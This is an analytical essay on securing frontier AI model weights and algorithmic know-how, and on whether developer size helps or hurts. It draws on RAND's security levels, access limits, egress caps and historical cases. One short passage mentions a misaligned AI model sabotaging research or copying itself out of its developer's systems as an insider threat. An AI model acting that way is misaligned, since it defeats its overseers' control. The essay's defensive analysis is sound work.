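# Are large AI developers harder to secure than small ones?

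## Model weights, attackers and the question of size

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Its most valuable possession is its model weights, a very large set of numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Security researchers and the firms themselves have been trying to work out how to prevent their theft, and they debate whether this is easier for a large developer or a small one. A large firm can pay for more guards, engineers and special hardware, but it also has more employees, software, suppliers and customers, any of which may give an attacker a way in.

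### Why a stolen copy is worth so much

A thief who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the expense of producing them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, as well as a rumoured ten terabytes or more of training data for GPT-4. Those models are now old, and the sums exclude salaries and infrastructure. Running a finished model is much cheaper, at under half a cent per thousand tokens by RAND's figure (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into, but may be able to infer it from the weights.

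Model theft raises concerns beyond money. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND report's first author, pointed out that most of a developer's controls stop working once a copy is stolen. The developer cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's machines, and the thief can train away its refusals. Rodriguez asked whether a theft matters much when a better model will appear before long. Nevo thought that this depends on the thief. For a country in an economic race, a stolen model loses value with age, though it might still bring years of advantage. Someone who wants the model in order to do something terrible has no reason to care that the developer has since built a better one.

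### Why weights are easier to guard than know-how

Two properties of model weights help the defender. The files are large (RAND assumed terabytes for a frontier model), which makes theft easier to notice or block. Few people need to read the weights in full, because most work with a model can go through an interface that doesn't expose them. A developer can therefore keep the weights in a few controlled places and monitor the data leaving them. But it can't simply store the weights offline, because paying customers expect the model to be available at all hours.

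Know-how is much harder to contain than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and design knowledge that improve AI systems. These are found in source code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, and some can be shared in a brief conversation or read at a glance from a screen. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that a thief may need only a couple of lines of code to steal an algorithmic secret. More people also need this know-how, since every researcher who improves the model and every engineer who speeds it up has to know how it works.

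A recent case, known here only second-hand, shows how protecting a model's weights differs from protecting the methods used to train it. According to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a Vox report, a group from a start-up needed less than twelve hours to get into Anthropic's Slack, where staff discuss unreleased models. A former OpenAI researcher told Vox that such conversations can reveal how a firm trains its models even if the intruders never obtain the weights. A firm can still keep its weights in one place as it grows, but it has no comparable way to contain its methods.

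### RAND's five attackers and five levels

For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and sorted attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection a system needs against attackers in the category with the same number. The levels are cumulative, so a firm at SL3 also meets the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

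| Attackers | Who they are | Level | What the system should stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers making wholly untargeted attacks | SL1 | Amateur attempts |
| OC2 | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority jobs | SL2 | Most opportunistic professional efforts |
| OC3 | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders |
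| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies, in operations they can run over 100 times a year | SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they put first | SL5 | Most top-priority operations by those states |

SL2 does not cover insiders, who are first included at SL3, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. A firm that claims SL2 is therefore not claiming protection against its own staff, which matters when comparing large and small developers on this scale.

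RAND is also more cautious about SL5, the highest level. It wrote that a system at any of the first four levels can "likely" thwart its attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, because several of the necessary tools did not exist and developers would probably need help from national security agencies. Some of its experts believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

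*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a cross-industry group called the SL5 Task Force, describes an OC5 operation as comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The group wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, puts current best practice below SL5 and expects it to stay there, on the default path, until after AI systems have begun to automate AI research. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, likewise found no existing facility that could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a state that had made stealing it a priority.

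Developers' actual security levels are harder to establish, because they publish little and nobody has audited them in public. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from some time after April 2026, gives the most recent public estimate, which is broadly SL3 with a few SL4 measures. Its examples of SL4 measures come from Anthropic, which lets only approved programs run on some systems and caps the speed at which data can leave its network (an egress limit), although SL4 would call for hardware to enforce that cap. The estimate is one writer's reading of company documents, and it is slightly at odds with the essay's own list of lapses at Anthropic that spring, including one in which an unauthorised group reached an unreleased model through a contractor's access.

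Earlier guesses were lower. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4 and some much further back. A company-by-company assessment, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, put OpenAI slightly above SL2, accepted Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2, and found it very implausible that xAI could stop a motivated thief without state backing, as the company claimed. Anthropic's target was roughly SL3 in the earlier version of its policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The attackers it listed included organised criminals, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees, but state programmes only where they used broad, untargeted techniques. The estimates, none of which groups developers by size, have probably risen because security has improved,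 though different people made them by different methods.

### Attack surface and insiders

An organisation's attack surface is all the points through which an attacker could get in: people, software, machines, buildings and suppliers. RAND listed 38 routes to the weights in nine groups, ranging from unpatched software to bribery to the military takeover of a site, and warned that strong defences against one group do not make up for weak defences against another. A forgotten copy of the weights on a badly guarded server is enough to defeat an otherwise excellent system. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that when an attacker is persistent, "the attack surface is the vulnerability" and finding the particular bug is a detail.

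Thiergart's rule is that a more complex system has a larger attack surface. The rule is about complexity rather than headcount, but large organisations tend to accumulate complexity, and Nevo mentions that the software of leading AI developers can run to billions of lines of code. The argument about size depends heavily on how closely size and complexity are linked.

People are the part of the attack surface that grows most visibly with a firm. An insider is anyone with authorised access who misuses it, or whose access someone else uses. A malicious insider acts on their own account, out of grievance, greed or conviction, like the disgruntled employee in RAND's OC3 category. A coerced or recruited insider works for somebody else. The methods RAND lists include bribery, extortion and "candidate placement", where the attacker gets its own person hired by the target.

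An attacker exploits an unwitting insider by stealing their password or infecting their laptop, then acting with their permissions. The breach of LastPass, which stores people's passwords, started this way, through a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. A background check would not have helped, because the employee had no bad intentions. But some defences work against all three kinds of insider. As RAND observes, a developer that makes it hard for its own staff to take the weights also makes it hard for an outsider pretending to be one of them.

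Thiergart and colleagues add a newer possible attacker, the AI model itself. A misaligned or compromised model with access to a developer's systems might sabotage research or try to copy itself outside those systems. They treat this as a distinct form of insider threat.

### Two claims about size, and four meanings of the word

Security quickly gets more expensive as a developer moves up RAND's scale. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. From SL4 up, a security team also needs people with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies. Such people are scarce, and Constantin (2026) reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI developers have begun to recruit them from the agencies.

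These costs are the basis for the claim that strict security requirements favour large developers and are a barrier to entry for small ones. Much of the cost of high security (the hardened data centre, the specialist team, the outside testers) is about the same whatever the size of the firm, and a large developer can spread it over far more revenue.

The counterargument is that a large developer has more to protect. It has more people with access, more partners, more internal tools and more deployments, and each of them adds attack surface. A small closed team with one model and few ways in might therefore reach the same security level for less money.

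People who argue about these two claims often mean different things by "large". They may mean the number of staff. They may also mean the size of the insider pool, the people whose access would let them, or someone controlling them, take the protected asset. RAND's experts disagreed over whether a secure developer has to cut this pool to the low tens. A third meaning is the number of deployments, the places and forms in which the model runs. A model may run only on the developer's own machines for research and internal use, or it may also serve the public over the internet and run on an outside customer's premises. The fourth meaning is total spending, on security and on everything else. Computing can be a very large part of that total.

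These four can vary independently. One developer might have 4,000 employees, 20 of whom can read the weights, while another has 150 employees, 60 of whom can. The first has more than 26 times the staff but a third as many insiders with that access. A team of 150 may also rent an enormous amount of computing, which makes it small in headcount but large in spending, with a great deal of hardware and software to look after. And a firm with thousands of employees may never deploy its most dangerous model outside the company.

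The effect of size also depends on the asset. A firm can keep the number of insiders with access to its weights small as its staff grows, but it mostly cannot do the same for know-how, because researchers have to understand the methods they work on. The number of people who could reveal those methods therefore grows roughly in line with the research staff.

The barrier-to-entry claim is about spending, while the counterargument is about the other three measures of size. Most versions of the counterargument assume that more staff means wider access, without showing that it does. A large firm might have far more to defend than a small rival and still find the defence easier to afford, so both claims could be true. Deciding between them requires knowing how fast access, deployments and internal systems grow as a developer does, and whether the extra cost of protecting them exceeds the saving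 from spreading fixed security costs across a larger firm.

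## The view that growth makes a developer harder to secure

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson made a careful version of the counterargument in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person.) They considered whether the West should merge its competing AI developers into a single project with heavy US government involvement, and found it unclear whether a merger would improve or weaken security.

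### Security systems, people and buildings

Hadshar and Davidson accepted that, other things being equal, one merged project would be more secure than three separate developers. Three developers have three sets of security systems, any of which can fail, and perhaps more models to guard between them than a single project would have. The merged project would also have more money than any one of the three, and would probably get the government's own security.

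Merging AI developers into one project would reduce the number of security systems, but the number of people and buildings depends on the projects' total size. If the merged project grew far beyond the combined size of the developers it replaced, the extra people and buildings could outweigh the gain from having fewer systems.

Hadshar later illustrated this with three labs of 100 employees each. The government merges them to beat China and pours in resources, so the project ends up with 1,000 people instead of 300. Whether the merged project has a larger attack surface depends on how much each separate set of security systems and each employee adds. If these amounts are *a* and *b* respectively, the three labs have an attack surface of 3*a* + 300*b*, and the merged project has *a* + 1,000*b*. The merged project is more exposed if 700*b* is greater than 2*a*, which means that one set of security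 systems adds less exposure than 350 employees do.

Forethought described the essay as a rough research note and did not estimate either quantity. The algebra also treats every employee as equally dangerous, which favors the view. If only the insider pool matters, a merged project of 1,000 people might have 40 such insiders, compared with 20 at each of the three labs. It would then have fewer insiders and fewer systems, despite having more than three times the staff.

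The essay describes a way that growth could make a developer less secure, but its two writers expected, on balance, that the larger, merged project's weights would be harder to steal. They were unsure whether theft would become less likely overall, because the merged project might also provoke more serious attacks.

### One large developer against what?

One reader of the essay objected that the merged project should be compared with all the separate projects together. The reader argued that, for a fixed amount of total resources, merging probably shrinks the attack surface. For example, a security team would have to check one set of software libraries instead of the three somewhat different sets that three labs would have used. This is consistent with the algebra, in which the merged project's attack surface is always smaller by 2*a* when there are 300 people in both cases.

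Hadshar answered that she had been comparing it with all of them together. She argued that the total would grow, because a government that centralised AI development to beat China would also spend and hire far more. The two therefore disagree mainly about how many people a government would hire, which is a political forecast. Neither claimed that 300 people become harder to secure when they move into one organisation.

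The same reader conceded that a large merged project could well have more attack surface than a single existing lab, but considered this the wrong comparison. It is wrong for deciding how many AI projects a country should have, but it suits a firm deciding whether to hire another thousand people, or a regulator who wants to know whether a small lab could match a large one's security for less money. On that narrower question, the reader and Hadshar agree that the larger organisation can have more to defend.

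Another reader argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them, because a thief who wants a model of a certain capability can target whichever developer guards it worst. The reader added that more projects with the same capability mean more people who can leak information, either carelessly or as spies.

This can be true even if growth makes each developer harder to secure. In a hypothetical example, three small developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of having their weights stolen over some period, so the chance of at least one theft is about 27 percent. If a single large developer with a 20 percent chance replaced them, it would be twice as exposed as each of them was, but the country would be less likely to suffer a theft. A firm worried about its own weights and a government worried about anybody's weights could therefore prefer developers of different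 sizes.

Hadshar had two answers to the weakest-link argument. The first was that several projects need only be secure enough for the risk, not as secure as a single project would be. She expected the American government could bring between two and five projects up to SL4, and perhaps to SL5. The second was that a single project might employ more people than the several it replaced, for the reason in her example, so it might not have fewer potential leakers. She still thought one project would probably be more secure than several, though she was less certain than the reader.

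The weakest-link argument is weaker when developers hold very different things. A thief who robs a lab two years behind the frontier doesn't get a frontier model. The argument also applies within a single firm, since a thief needs only one weak point, and there it supports the view that growth makes a developer harder to secure. RAND's 2024 report on model weights covers five settings in which a developer may have to protect them: training, research, internal use, a public service over the internet, and a customer's own premises. A team that releases nothing has to secure only the first three, while a developer that sells its model in every form has to secure all five.

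### How many people can have access to the weights?

The view that growth makes a developer harder to secure looks strongest if the number of people with access matters more than anything else. RAND's interviewees disagreed sharply about this. Some insisted that model weights cannot be secure unless a developer aggressively cuts the number of people authorised to access them, for example to the low tens. Others said such a cut would be unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

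Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Another 12 came from government security work or the security industry, and the rest were independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. The interviewees generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but they disagreed about how much a smaller pool would help and how much it would hinder work. RAND didn't attribute the positions, so it is unclear whether security staff were on one side and the people whose research the limits would slow down were on the other.

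In its benchmark for SL3, RAND settled on limits that depend on the kind of access:

| Kind of access to the weights | Most people allowed |
|---|---|
| Running one's own code on them, with a cap on how much data comes out | 100 |
| Working with them directly on an isolated network | 50 |
| Making copies of them | 20 |

The limits are the same for developers of any size, which gives small teams an advantage. A team of 60 meets the 100-person limit without excluding anyone, while a firm with 1,000 researchers has to exclude at least 900 of them and find another way for them to do their jobs.

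Tighter limits produce the same pattern. If only 20 people may have access, a lab with 60 researchers excludes two-thirds of them, and a lab with 1,000 excludes 98 percent. If every excluded researcher would have used the access and loses the same amount of work without it, the average loss per researcher is about 47 percent higher at the larger lab. Further growth can raise that loss only slightly, because the larger lab already excludes nearly all of its researchers.

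RAND thought developers could avoid much of this loss by building better interfaces to the weights. If that works, a large developer can grow without giving more people direct access, and the cost of building the interface probably rises more slowly than the number of people who use it. The dispute over the low tens therefore supports the view only to the extent that a growing developer has to widen direct access, and none of the interviewees' reported positions shows that it does.

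The view has stronger support when the secret is a method. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights says that wider internal access enlarges the attack surface, and that the risk of theft or leakage generally rises with the number of employees or contractors who work with an insight. An interface helps less here, because staff have to know a technique to apply it. People who leave the firm take some of that knowledge with them.

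Experts consulted for the 2026 report rated several ways of stealing know-how as feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems and approaching former employees. According to RAND, these succeed mainly because of the defender's human and process failures. A large developer has more staff who can make such mistakes and, over time, more former staff. It can still confine knowledge of a particular method to a team of 15, and RAND made such compartmentalisation its central principle for protecting insights. But RAND expected protecting insights to require broader restrictions on daily work than protecting weights, and a large developer would have to impose them on more people.

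### Higher cost, higher unit cost or higher risk

People who say that large developers are harder to secure could be making any of three claims:

- **Total cost:** a larger developer has to spend more to reach a given security level.
- **Unit cost:** a larger developer has to spend more *per unit of output* to reach that level.
- **Risk at equal spending:** if a large and a small developer spend the same amount on security, the large one is left with more risk.

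Only the unit-cost claim describes a diseconomy of scale in the strict sense. The other two claims, that a large developer must spend more to reach the same security level and that it carries more risk at equal spending, are closely related. Suppose a small developer can reach SL3 for $50 million and a large one needs $80 million. If the large developer spends only $50 million, it falls short of SL3 and so carries more risk than the small one. Conversely, if a large developer carries more risk at equal spending, it must spend more to match the small one's security, provided that extra spending improves security. Neither claim implies a higher unit cost. If the large developer produces ten times as much, its $80 million is far less per unit than the small developer's $50 million.

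RAND's SL3 benchmark for the size of a security team is two dozen people or 5 percent of the organisation's headcount, whichever is larger. The benchmark therefore rises with headcount once an organisation has more than 480 employees.

| Employees | Security staff needed | Security staff per 100 employees |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24 | 40 |
| 150 | 24 | 16 |
| 480 | 24 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 5 |

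Under RAND's rule, the firm with 4,000 employees needs more than eight times as many security staff as the firm with 150, so the total-cost claim holds. The unit-cost claim fails because the number of security staff per employee falls steeply until the firm reaches 480 people and then stays level. The rule is a benchmark drawn up with experts, not a measurement of what firms need, but it shows how some experienced people expect the work to grow. The cost of other SL3 measures probably grows in a similar way. Background checks cover every employee and guards have to sweep every site for intruders, so these costs rise roughly in line with the number of people and buildings, which leaves unit cost about the same.

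The result also depends on the unit used to measure a developer's size. If a developer doubles its staff and its security bill while tripling its revenue, the security cost per employee stays the same and the cost per dollar of revenue falls by a third. The cost per frontier model trained could rise sharply, because a firm can add thousands of salespeople and engineers without training any more models.

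Most statements of the view support either the total-cost claim or the claim about risk at equal spending. Hadshar and Davidson argued that enough extra people and buildings could make a project less secure, but they did not compare unit costs. They also expected the larger project to have more to spend, so they were not assuming equal spending. The interviewees who wanted access cut to the low tens of people made a strong claim about risk. If they are right, no security budget makes up for letting too many people reach the weights. RAND's point about know-how is also about risk, but it concerns how many people know a particular secret, which may be far fewer than the firm employs.

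The fixed limit on access comes closest to a true diseconomy of scale, because the share of researchers shut out rises as the developer grows. But this effect levels off, and good interfaces would reduce it.

The claim that a larger developer is at greater risk for the same security spending matters most for a developer that is growing quickly. If its staff doubles in a year and its security team doesn't, it becomes less secure, even if a firm of its new size could afford a larger security team.

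Establishing the unit-cost claim would require finding a part of the security work that grows faster than the developer does. Connections between internal systems are a plausible candidate. Ten systems can be paired in 45 ways and 20 systems in 190, so a security team that had to examine every possible connection would have more than four times as much work when the number of systems doubled. Real firms connect only some of their systems, and a good security team will prevent many of the connections that staff would like to make, so the unit-cost claim depends on how well security teams limit those connections.

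## The view that access rules matter more than size

Some people think a developer's access rules matter more than its size. A large developer could let only a few dozen employees handle the model weights and give the rest of its staff little more access than outsiders have. Its exposure would then depend on that small group, the software they use and the permission they need, and hiring another thousand people would change little.

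RAND's 2024 report on model weights comes close to this view in its advice on insiders. It describes as critical both reducing the number of people with authorised access and hardening the interfaces those people use so that they can't take the weights. A firm of any size can adopt both measures, but size may still affect how well they work and how long the firm maintains them.

### Using the weights without copying them

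On an ordinary server, anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND's SL3 benchmark therefore removes direct read access for everyone, including authorised researchers, and has them work through a restricted interface, of which RAND suggests three kinds.

The narrowest interface offers only functions that the security team has checked. A public service needs very few, because it only takes in text and returns tokens. Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, needs more. RAND proposed a pair of functions that would let trusted researchers fine-tune a model without the weights leaving the server. One takes an input as a list of numbers and returns the results from the model's last layer. The other takes the corrections the researcher wants at that layer and works backwards from them to the input.

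These functions are hard to check because one that seems harmless in a single call can leak the whole model over many calls. A thief could, for example, take a function that returns the weight at a given position and call it for every position. RAND warned that letting engineers supply their own loss function, the formula that scores a model's output, has the same flaw.

A looser interface lets researchers run any code they like on the weights, inside an environment that limits how much data can leave. The third option is an isolated room where engineers can do whatever they want with the weights, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may carry an electronic device in or out. This works because people can carry out very little data in their memories and notebooks. RAND thought it promising for the most flexible work, though expensive and hard to scale.

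Adding users to an interface takes little extra work, but more varied research requires more checking. A firm with forty research programmes will probably need more functions than a firm with four, and with each new function, reviewers could miss a way to extract the weights.

### Approval by a second person

Under two-party authorisation, an engineer who wants to do something sensitive, such as copying the weights to a new data centre, first files a request. The system does nothing until a second authorised person reviews and approves the request, then carries out only that action and records both names. For full copies of the weights, RAND wanted several people to approve each case, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, and the number of copies to be fixed in advance.

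The two-person approval rule stops a lone thief or an outsider with one employee's stolen password. It doesn't stop two insiders who collude, which becomes more likely as the number of insiders grows, and it does little if the second person approves every request without reading it. Someone who can alter the approval software can also bypass the rule, so the developer has to apply the same rule to changes in that software.

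Small firms may find it harder than large ones to require a second person's approval for access requests. The second person has to understand the request and be independent enough to refuse it. If a start-up has two infrastructure engineers, they will routinely approve each other's requests, and neither has much reason to look closely.

### Slowing the data down

An egress limit slows theft by capping how fast data can leave a network. At 10 megabits per second, one terabyte takes a little over nine days to copy out, which gives the security team nine days to notice a transfer running at the full rate. A thief who used only a tenth of that rate, to hide among ordinary traffic, would need about three months.

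The theft takes nine days only if the thief wants the whole file. Models still perform decently with 4-bit weights, so a thief could compress a terabyte of 16-bit weights to 250 gigabytes and copy them out in a little over two days. In some designs, a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. RAND advised developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the file. At a tenth of its size, a one-terabyte file would take 22 hours to steal.

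RAND suggested much tighter limits, with less than 1 percent of the weights' size leaving in a year. It gave the example of a server that releases 400 kilobytes an hour, which would take about 285 years to release a terabyte. RAND also suggested that approved researchers could have a quota of one gigabyte a month each, on at most 50 accounts. For a one-terabyte model, these quotas would exceed the 1 percent limit. A single researcher who used the full quota would take out 12 gigabytes a year, more than 1 percent, and all 50 together could take out the whole terabyte in 20 months. The quotas make sense for a much larger model, or for far fewer accounts.

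Having more customers makes it harder for a developer to limit outgoing data, even if headcount makes no difference. The text that a public service sends out grows with the number of customers, while the weights stay the same size. A cap of ten million bits a second allows roughly 300,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each. A developer whose service outgrows that has to raise the cap or run the service from more sites, each with its own copy of the weights to guard.

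RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to it.

### Dividing up what people know

Compartmentalisation restricts each person to the information their work requires. RAND's 2026 report on algorithmic insights illustrates this with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has found a recipe for training models with much less computing power, and she needs to know how the recipe depends on the data. The report defines five insight security levels, based on the same five categories of attacker as the security levels for model weights, and Dr. Chen gets her answer in a different way at each level.

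| Level | How Chen gets her answer | What an intruder gains from her account or her team's systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | She reads the full recipe in the other team's files | The insights of every team |
| 2 | The other team's leader sends her a summary | Her own team's material and the summary |
| 3 | She receives a cleaned-up summary through a channel that logs the transfer and raises an alert | Much the same, but requests to many teams look suspicious |
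| 4 | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a unique mark | Nothing that the other team has encrypted with its own keys |
| 5 | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, and the summary crosses on a physical device under a two-person rule | Nothing from the other team, so the attacker needs a separate operation against it |

Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen saves it on her laptop.

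A large developer can divide its researchers into compartments, an advantage that people who argue from attack surface tend to overlook. Twelve researchers who do everything together can't do this without stopping work, so a spy among them learns everything. A developer with 600 researchers could form six groups of 100, and a spy in one group would miss most of what the other five know. But a thief who wants one particular method would have 100 people to approach at the large developer and only 12 at the small one.

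### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

In May 2025 Anthropic activated the security measures of its ASL-3 standard (AI Safety Level 3, a set of protections for more dangerous models). It described more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. Anthropic requires two-party authorisation for any access to the model weights, limits outbound data and restricts which programs can run. It called the limits on outbound data preliminary and acknowledged in the accompanying report that the first implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect".

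The same month, Anthropic changed which insiders the standard covers. Its policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. It defined a sophisticated insider by access rather than skill, as an employee who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access to them.

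The standard is a problem for the view that access rules matter most, because it left out the group that the view relies on. Anthropic committed to protecting the weights from the many employees outside that group. It also had controls on the people inside it, such as the two-party rule, but did not promise that these controls would stop a determined thief. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the exclusion reflects its 2025 rules and may no longer apply.

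SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report, based on unnamed people close to the company, that OpenAI had tightened its control of sensitive information and its vetting of staff. The changes reportedly sped up after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a rival model that January. According to The Decoder's account of the same report, staff could work only on projects they were cleared for, under a policy OpenAI called "information tenting". While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, only people with access could discuss it with the team. OpenAI also kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection.

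These measures resemble the ones RAND recommends, but neither company's account gives the number of people inside the tents or in the group with access to the weights. A tent also does little to protect a project if every engineer can read the repository that holds its code. And people can have access to a model without having access to its weights. The group that reached an unreleased Anthropic model through a contractor in spring 2026 could use the model but may not have been able to copy its weights.

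### Three secretive organisations

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". Most of the workers who enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know what they were making. In this respect the project fits the access-rules view, since tens of thousands of people worked on the bomb without being able to reveal the secret.

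The secret leaked through people who needed to know it for their work. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb and gave a Soviet courier a description of it in June 1945, a month before the first test. Theodore Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, had offered his help to the Soviets the previous autumn, aged 19. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American design. Groves had wanted compartments inside Los Alamos too, but its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that the scientists be able to discuss the work with each other. Stricter compartments might have reduced what Hall learned, but they would have limited Fuchs less, because his own job was close to the centre of the design.

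George Koval, a Soviet agent at Oak Ridge, checked radiation levels, a job that took him through much of the plant although he was not a senior scientist or part of the design team. Compartments protect poorly against people whose work crosses them, and every large organisation has such people.

Lockheed's Skunk Works is a more encouraging case. Kelly Johnson founded this small design group in 1943 inside a company with tens of thousands of employees. One of his rules was to restrict the number of people connected with a project "in an almost vicious manner", to 10 to 25 percent of the normal number. The group later built the F-117 stealth aircraft, which first flew in 1981. The US government did not acknowledge the aircraft until 1988, although the press had guessed at it earlier.

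So a very large firm can keep a small closed group inside it for years. But Johnson wrote the rule largely to build aircraft quickly, and one famous success is little evidence of how often such groups keep their secrets. If a foreign intelligence service had secretly copied the drawings, the public might never have found out.

The US National Security Agency had strict compartments when Edward Snowden took a large number of its documents in 2013. Snowden was a contractor who had worked for the agency as a system administrator. Administrators need wide access to keep systems running, so they can often reach files they don't need to read for their work. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, said afterwards that it had about 1,000 system administrators. He introduced a two-person rule for them and planned to cut their number by about 90 percent by automating most of their work.

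Three years later the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had not fully applied the two-person rule in its data centres and machine rooms, and did not know how many people had privileged access. In 2016 the FBI also arrested Harold Martin, another contractor, who had been taking classified material home for about two decades. Prosecutors said it included up to 50 terabytes of digital data, more than enough to hold a frontier model. He carried much of the material out of the building himself, which a cap on network traffic would not have stopped.

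The NSA case is the hardest of the three to reconcile with the access-rules view. The agency had good rules, a large budget and a recent disaster to motivate it, but it still could not count its privileged users. It needed many administrators because it had many systems, so its size increased the number of people it had to trust. Alexander's plan to automate the administrators' work would have weakened that link. A developer could also weaken the link by running its computers with very few administrators, but it would then have to secure the automation.

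### Methods that many people have to know

The main objection to relying on access rules is that they protect weights much better than methods. With a limit on outgoing data of 400 kilobytes an hour, stealing a one-terabyte model would take 285 years, but the same limit would let out about 65,000 words of plain text every hour. A valuable training recipe might take up a few pages, which would leave within a minute.

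RAND published its framework for protecting such insights in July 2026, based on a literature review, interviews and a workshop with 20 experts. The framework lists 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from the earlier report on weights. The six new ones include shoulder surfing, surveillance inside and outside the building, recruiting or questioning former employees, and drawing information out of current staff in conversation. Most of the new ones work because people can see, remember and repeat an insight, which they can't do with a trillion weights. RAND's second security level for weights requires developers to keep them on servers and off laptops, which removes many routes of attack at once. RAND thought it would be extremely difficult, and possibly infeasible, to isolate insights in a comparable way.

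The most valuable insights also tend not to be the easiest to guard. RAND's example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The experts ranked human intelligence, such as bribery, elicitation and planted employees, as their greatest concern. They were especially worried about staff letting things slip at conferences or social events, which no interface can prevent.

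Compartments still help, because they limit how much any one person can reveal. But even at RAND's fourth level, a planted employee can learn the insights of their own compartment, as Fuchs did. A developer also can't make the compartments very small without damaging the work, because researchers often need to combine ideas from several fields.

The access-rules view therefore holds better for weights than for methods. A developer can plausibly keep the group trusted with weights small as the firm grows, provided it also controls the administrators. For methods, access rules can slow the growth in the number of people who know a secret, but size still matters. A developer can also protect the two differently. RAND gives the example of one that pursues RAND's fourth security level for weights but stays at the second for methods, because it judges the weights to be the more likely target.

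### The cost to research

RAND expects its first two security levels for protecting insights to impose a minimal burden. The third imposes noticeable constraints, though defence contractors and other regulated firms already work similarly. The fourth would change employees' lives, because they could work remotely only from approved fixed locations, would have to report certain relationships and accept limits on foreign travel, and could not use AI coding assistants hosted elsewhere. At the fifth level, they could not work on insights remotely at all and might have to live on site.

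According to RAND, the experts mostly agreed that the security need was real and that these measures would be very burdensome. They disagreed about whether protecting the insights was worth the burden. That depends partly on how long an insight stays valuable, which may be weeks for one technique and years for another. Slowing a whole research team for six months makes little sense if a rival will discover the protected technique in two months.

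Historical cases suggest that how much access rules hinder work depends on whom they separate. The Skunk Works was closed to outsiders, but its engineers worked side by side and could see their whole project, and it was known for its speed. At Oak Ridge, the rules separated people who needed each other's knowledge. Physicists from Los Alamos found that Oak Ridge workers, who had not been told what the uranium was for, were storing it in ways that could have started a chain reaction. Richard Feynman later recounted that the army had to let him explain the danger before the plant could fix it.

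No good measurements exist of how much researcher time these restrictions take up at AI developers. Someone could get them fairly easily by comparing how long similar experiments take before and after a team moves behind a restricted interface or into a tent. If a good interface takes up 2 percent of researchers' time, a large developer can keep nearly everyone away from the weights, but if it takes up 30 percent, managers will grant exceptions and the trusted group will grow.

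The number of people with trusted access is also missing. Suppose a developer grew from 1,000 to 4,000 employees and published yearly counts of the people who could copy the weights, those who could change the systems that guard them, and those who knew its most important methods. If the first two counts each stayed near 20, size would matter little for the security of the weights. If each rose from 20 to 80, the access rules would only have kept both groups at 2 percent of staff.

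Counting the people who have access on paper would not be enough, as the NSA's experience shows. Under RAND's SL4 benchmark, developers try to steal their own weights, and the same exercise could test the access-rules view. Testers could start with an ordinary employee's account at a large developer and at a small one, and see how close each account gets them to a dummy file of weights. They could then repeat the attempt with a system administrator's account.

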